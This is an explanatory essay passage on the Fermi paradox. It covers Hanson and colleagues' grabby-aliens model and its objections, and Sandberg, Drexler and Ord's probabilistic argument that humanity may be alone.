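If intelligent life has to get through hard steps, humanity looks early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. A planet that stayed habitable for ten times as long as Earth would be a million times as likely to get through six hard steps. Most intelligent life should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put humanity in roughly the first tenth of advanced life to appear. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is in the first 1% in nearly all cases.

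Grabby aliens would remove the puzzle by limiting when civilisations like ours can appear. If they fill the universe within the next few billion years, they will control most of those long-lived planets before anyone like us can arise there. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared before then, so we should expect to find ourselves early.

Hanson and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how often grabby civilisations start. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming one within about 10 million years, and that we have no reason to think our time and place are unusual. Today's date is then like a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations start. They argue that this holds even if our descendants choose not to expand. Similarly, someone on a strange planet who can tell that they could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity, whether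 or not they jump.

### Why we would not see them coming

The model implies that grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe. If we could see one of their territories, it would typically look much larger than the full Moon. We don't see any, perhaps because the civilisations travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them.

Consider all the civilisations that began early enough and near enough for their first light to have reached us by now. If they expand at speed s and light travels at c, the share of them that should also have arrived is

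(s/c)³

because in any given time their ships fill a sphere of radius st, while the light fills one of radius ct.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Share that should already have arrived |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 97% |

If alien civilisations expanded at a tenth of light speed, nearly all those whose light had reached us would still be on their way, so we should see their territories across the sky. If they expanded at 99% of light speed, nearly all would already be here, and we would never have evolved. An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if expansion is fast. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence badly. They expect our descendants, if there are any, to meet grabby aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

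### How many idle civilisations there could be

The model also limits how common quiet civilisations can be. Suppose that for every civilisation that becomes grabby, R stay quiet. Hanson and colleagues calculated how large R must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in various places, assuming six hard steps and expansion close to light speed.

| Where and when we expect one other quiet civilisation | Quiet civilisations per grabby one |
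|---|---|
| Active anywhere at a time and place we could see today | More than 1,000 |
| In our Galaxy at any time so far | More than 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | More than 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Contented machines might last for billions, so that any that had ever arisen here would probably still exist, and then the middle row applies. But people who use idle AI to explain the Fermi paradox usually imagine that many civilisations have built it. For the Galaxy to hold 1,000 of these civilisations, R would have to be above 10 million, so fewer than one civilisation in 10 million could ever expand. If expansion happens at half the speed of light, the required ratio is an eighth as large, but still more than a million to one. If one civilisation in 100 expanded, a galaxy like ours would have only about a 1% chance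 of having produced even one quiet civilisation.

These limits would not apply if no civilisation ever expanded, since R would then be infinite and idle machines could be everywhere. However, this would leave humanity's early arrival unexplained, because machines that stay at home set no deadline for other civilisations to appear. Humanity would also have no chance of expanding, because the model puts that chance at 1/R for a civilisation like ours.

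### Objections to the grabby model

The case for being early depends on the hard steps. Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea, but Kipping reports that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged it in a 2025 paper. If complex life only had to wait for suitable conditions on Earth, for example, that wait was not a hard step. Fewer hard steps would make the date of our arrival less surprising and give us less reason to believe in a deadline. Kipping designed his model partly to avoid relying on hard steps. It shows how few launches could fill the universe, but it gives no independent reason to think that any have happened.

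Another objection is that planets around small stars may be poor places for life. Many always keep one side facing their star, and flares may strip their atmospheres. If such planets never produce intelligence, most of the long future that makes us look early is irrelevant. Hanson and colleagues reply that the objection works only if it rules out almost all small stars. They also think it assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, whereas many of these problems would hardly matter on an ocean-covered world. Nobody has found life on an ocean world elsewhere, so the disagreement remains open.

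The speed estimate assumes that alien territory looks different from the rest of the sky, which would be false if expansion were as quiet as Ivliev imagines. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast the civilisations expand. The rest of the model would still hold, provided we would notice if we lived inside such a territory. If expansion were slower, many borders would be in view, and astronomers could search for long circular arcs where one side looks slightly different from the other.

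### Dissolving the paradox

The Fermi paradox may not need an explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that people expect other civilisations to exist only because they put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation, as if they were certain of it.

They illustrate the mistake with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star. Suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best single guess for each is 0.1, and nine of these multiply to one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilisations. If the chance really were one in a billion at every star, the chance of an empty galaxy would be e^(−100), or about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

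But we don't know that the chance is one in a billion. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average was still 100 civilisations, but a few very crowded galaxies accounted for much of it, and half should have fewer than about nine. For example, if a galaxy is equally likely to contain 200 civilisations or none, the average is 100, yet it is empty half the time.

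Sandberg and colleagues next applied the method to published guesses at the number of civilisations in our Galaxy, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. They broke these estimates into their factors, picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but the results still gave a 30% chance (range 27–52%) that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance (range 0.2–20%) that we are alone in the observable universe.

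One weakness of this calculation is that it relies on published guesses, which reflect researchers' beliefs, and people who write about extraterrestrials may be unusually hopeful. Sandberg and colleagues therefore also estimated the uncertainty directly from the science and found far more of it, especially about how life begins. They conclude that there is a substantial probability that we are alone.

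They argue that a small uncertainty about chemistry can become an enormous uncertainty about how likely life is to begin. Suppose, to simplify, that life begins when one particular chain of RNA forms by chance. RNA has four kinds of unit, so a specific chain of 40 units would form about once in 10²⁴ attempts, and one of 100 units about once in 10⁶⁰. Many different chains might work, and chemistry might favour some of them, but nobody knows by how much. They let the fraction of suitable planets on which life capable of further evolution appears range over 200 powers of ten.

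The answer depends heavily on that range. If someone spread their belief evenly over all the powers of ten from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 1, nearly 90% of it would fall on values too small to produce even one expected case of life among the 5 × 10²² stars in the visible universe. If the range started at 10⁻²⁰ instead, none of it would. Critics can fairly say that the result comes mostly from choosing such a wide range. The best reply is that choosing a narrow one would assume knowledge about the origin of life that nobody has.

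The calculation treats the factors as independent, although a planet that is good for simple life may also be good for complex life. In the nine-factor example, this kind of correlation would strengthen the argument. If all nine factors rose and fell together, the galaxy would be empty about 28% of the time instead of 21%. The result would weaken only if a low value for one factor tended to go with a high value for another.

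*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) takes a related approach, using a model with eight uncertain parameters. It marks every combination for which the chance of contact is 5% or less, meaning we should expect silence. These combinations tend to involve civilisations with short space ages but do not fall into separate groups, so many different mixtures of assumptions would make silence likely. This is a reason not to look for a single cause, though counting combinations doesn't show which are likely.

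If probes can travel between galaxies, being alone in the Milky Way is not enough to explain why none have arrived. The 30% figure then matters less than the 10% one, and the explanation depends on the wider uncertainty about the origin of life. Finding independent life on Mars, which Hanson would regard as bad news, would rule out nearly all the tiny probabilities of life arising that make an empty universe plausible. Much of the paradox would then return, unless some later step turned out to be almost as unlikely.
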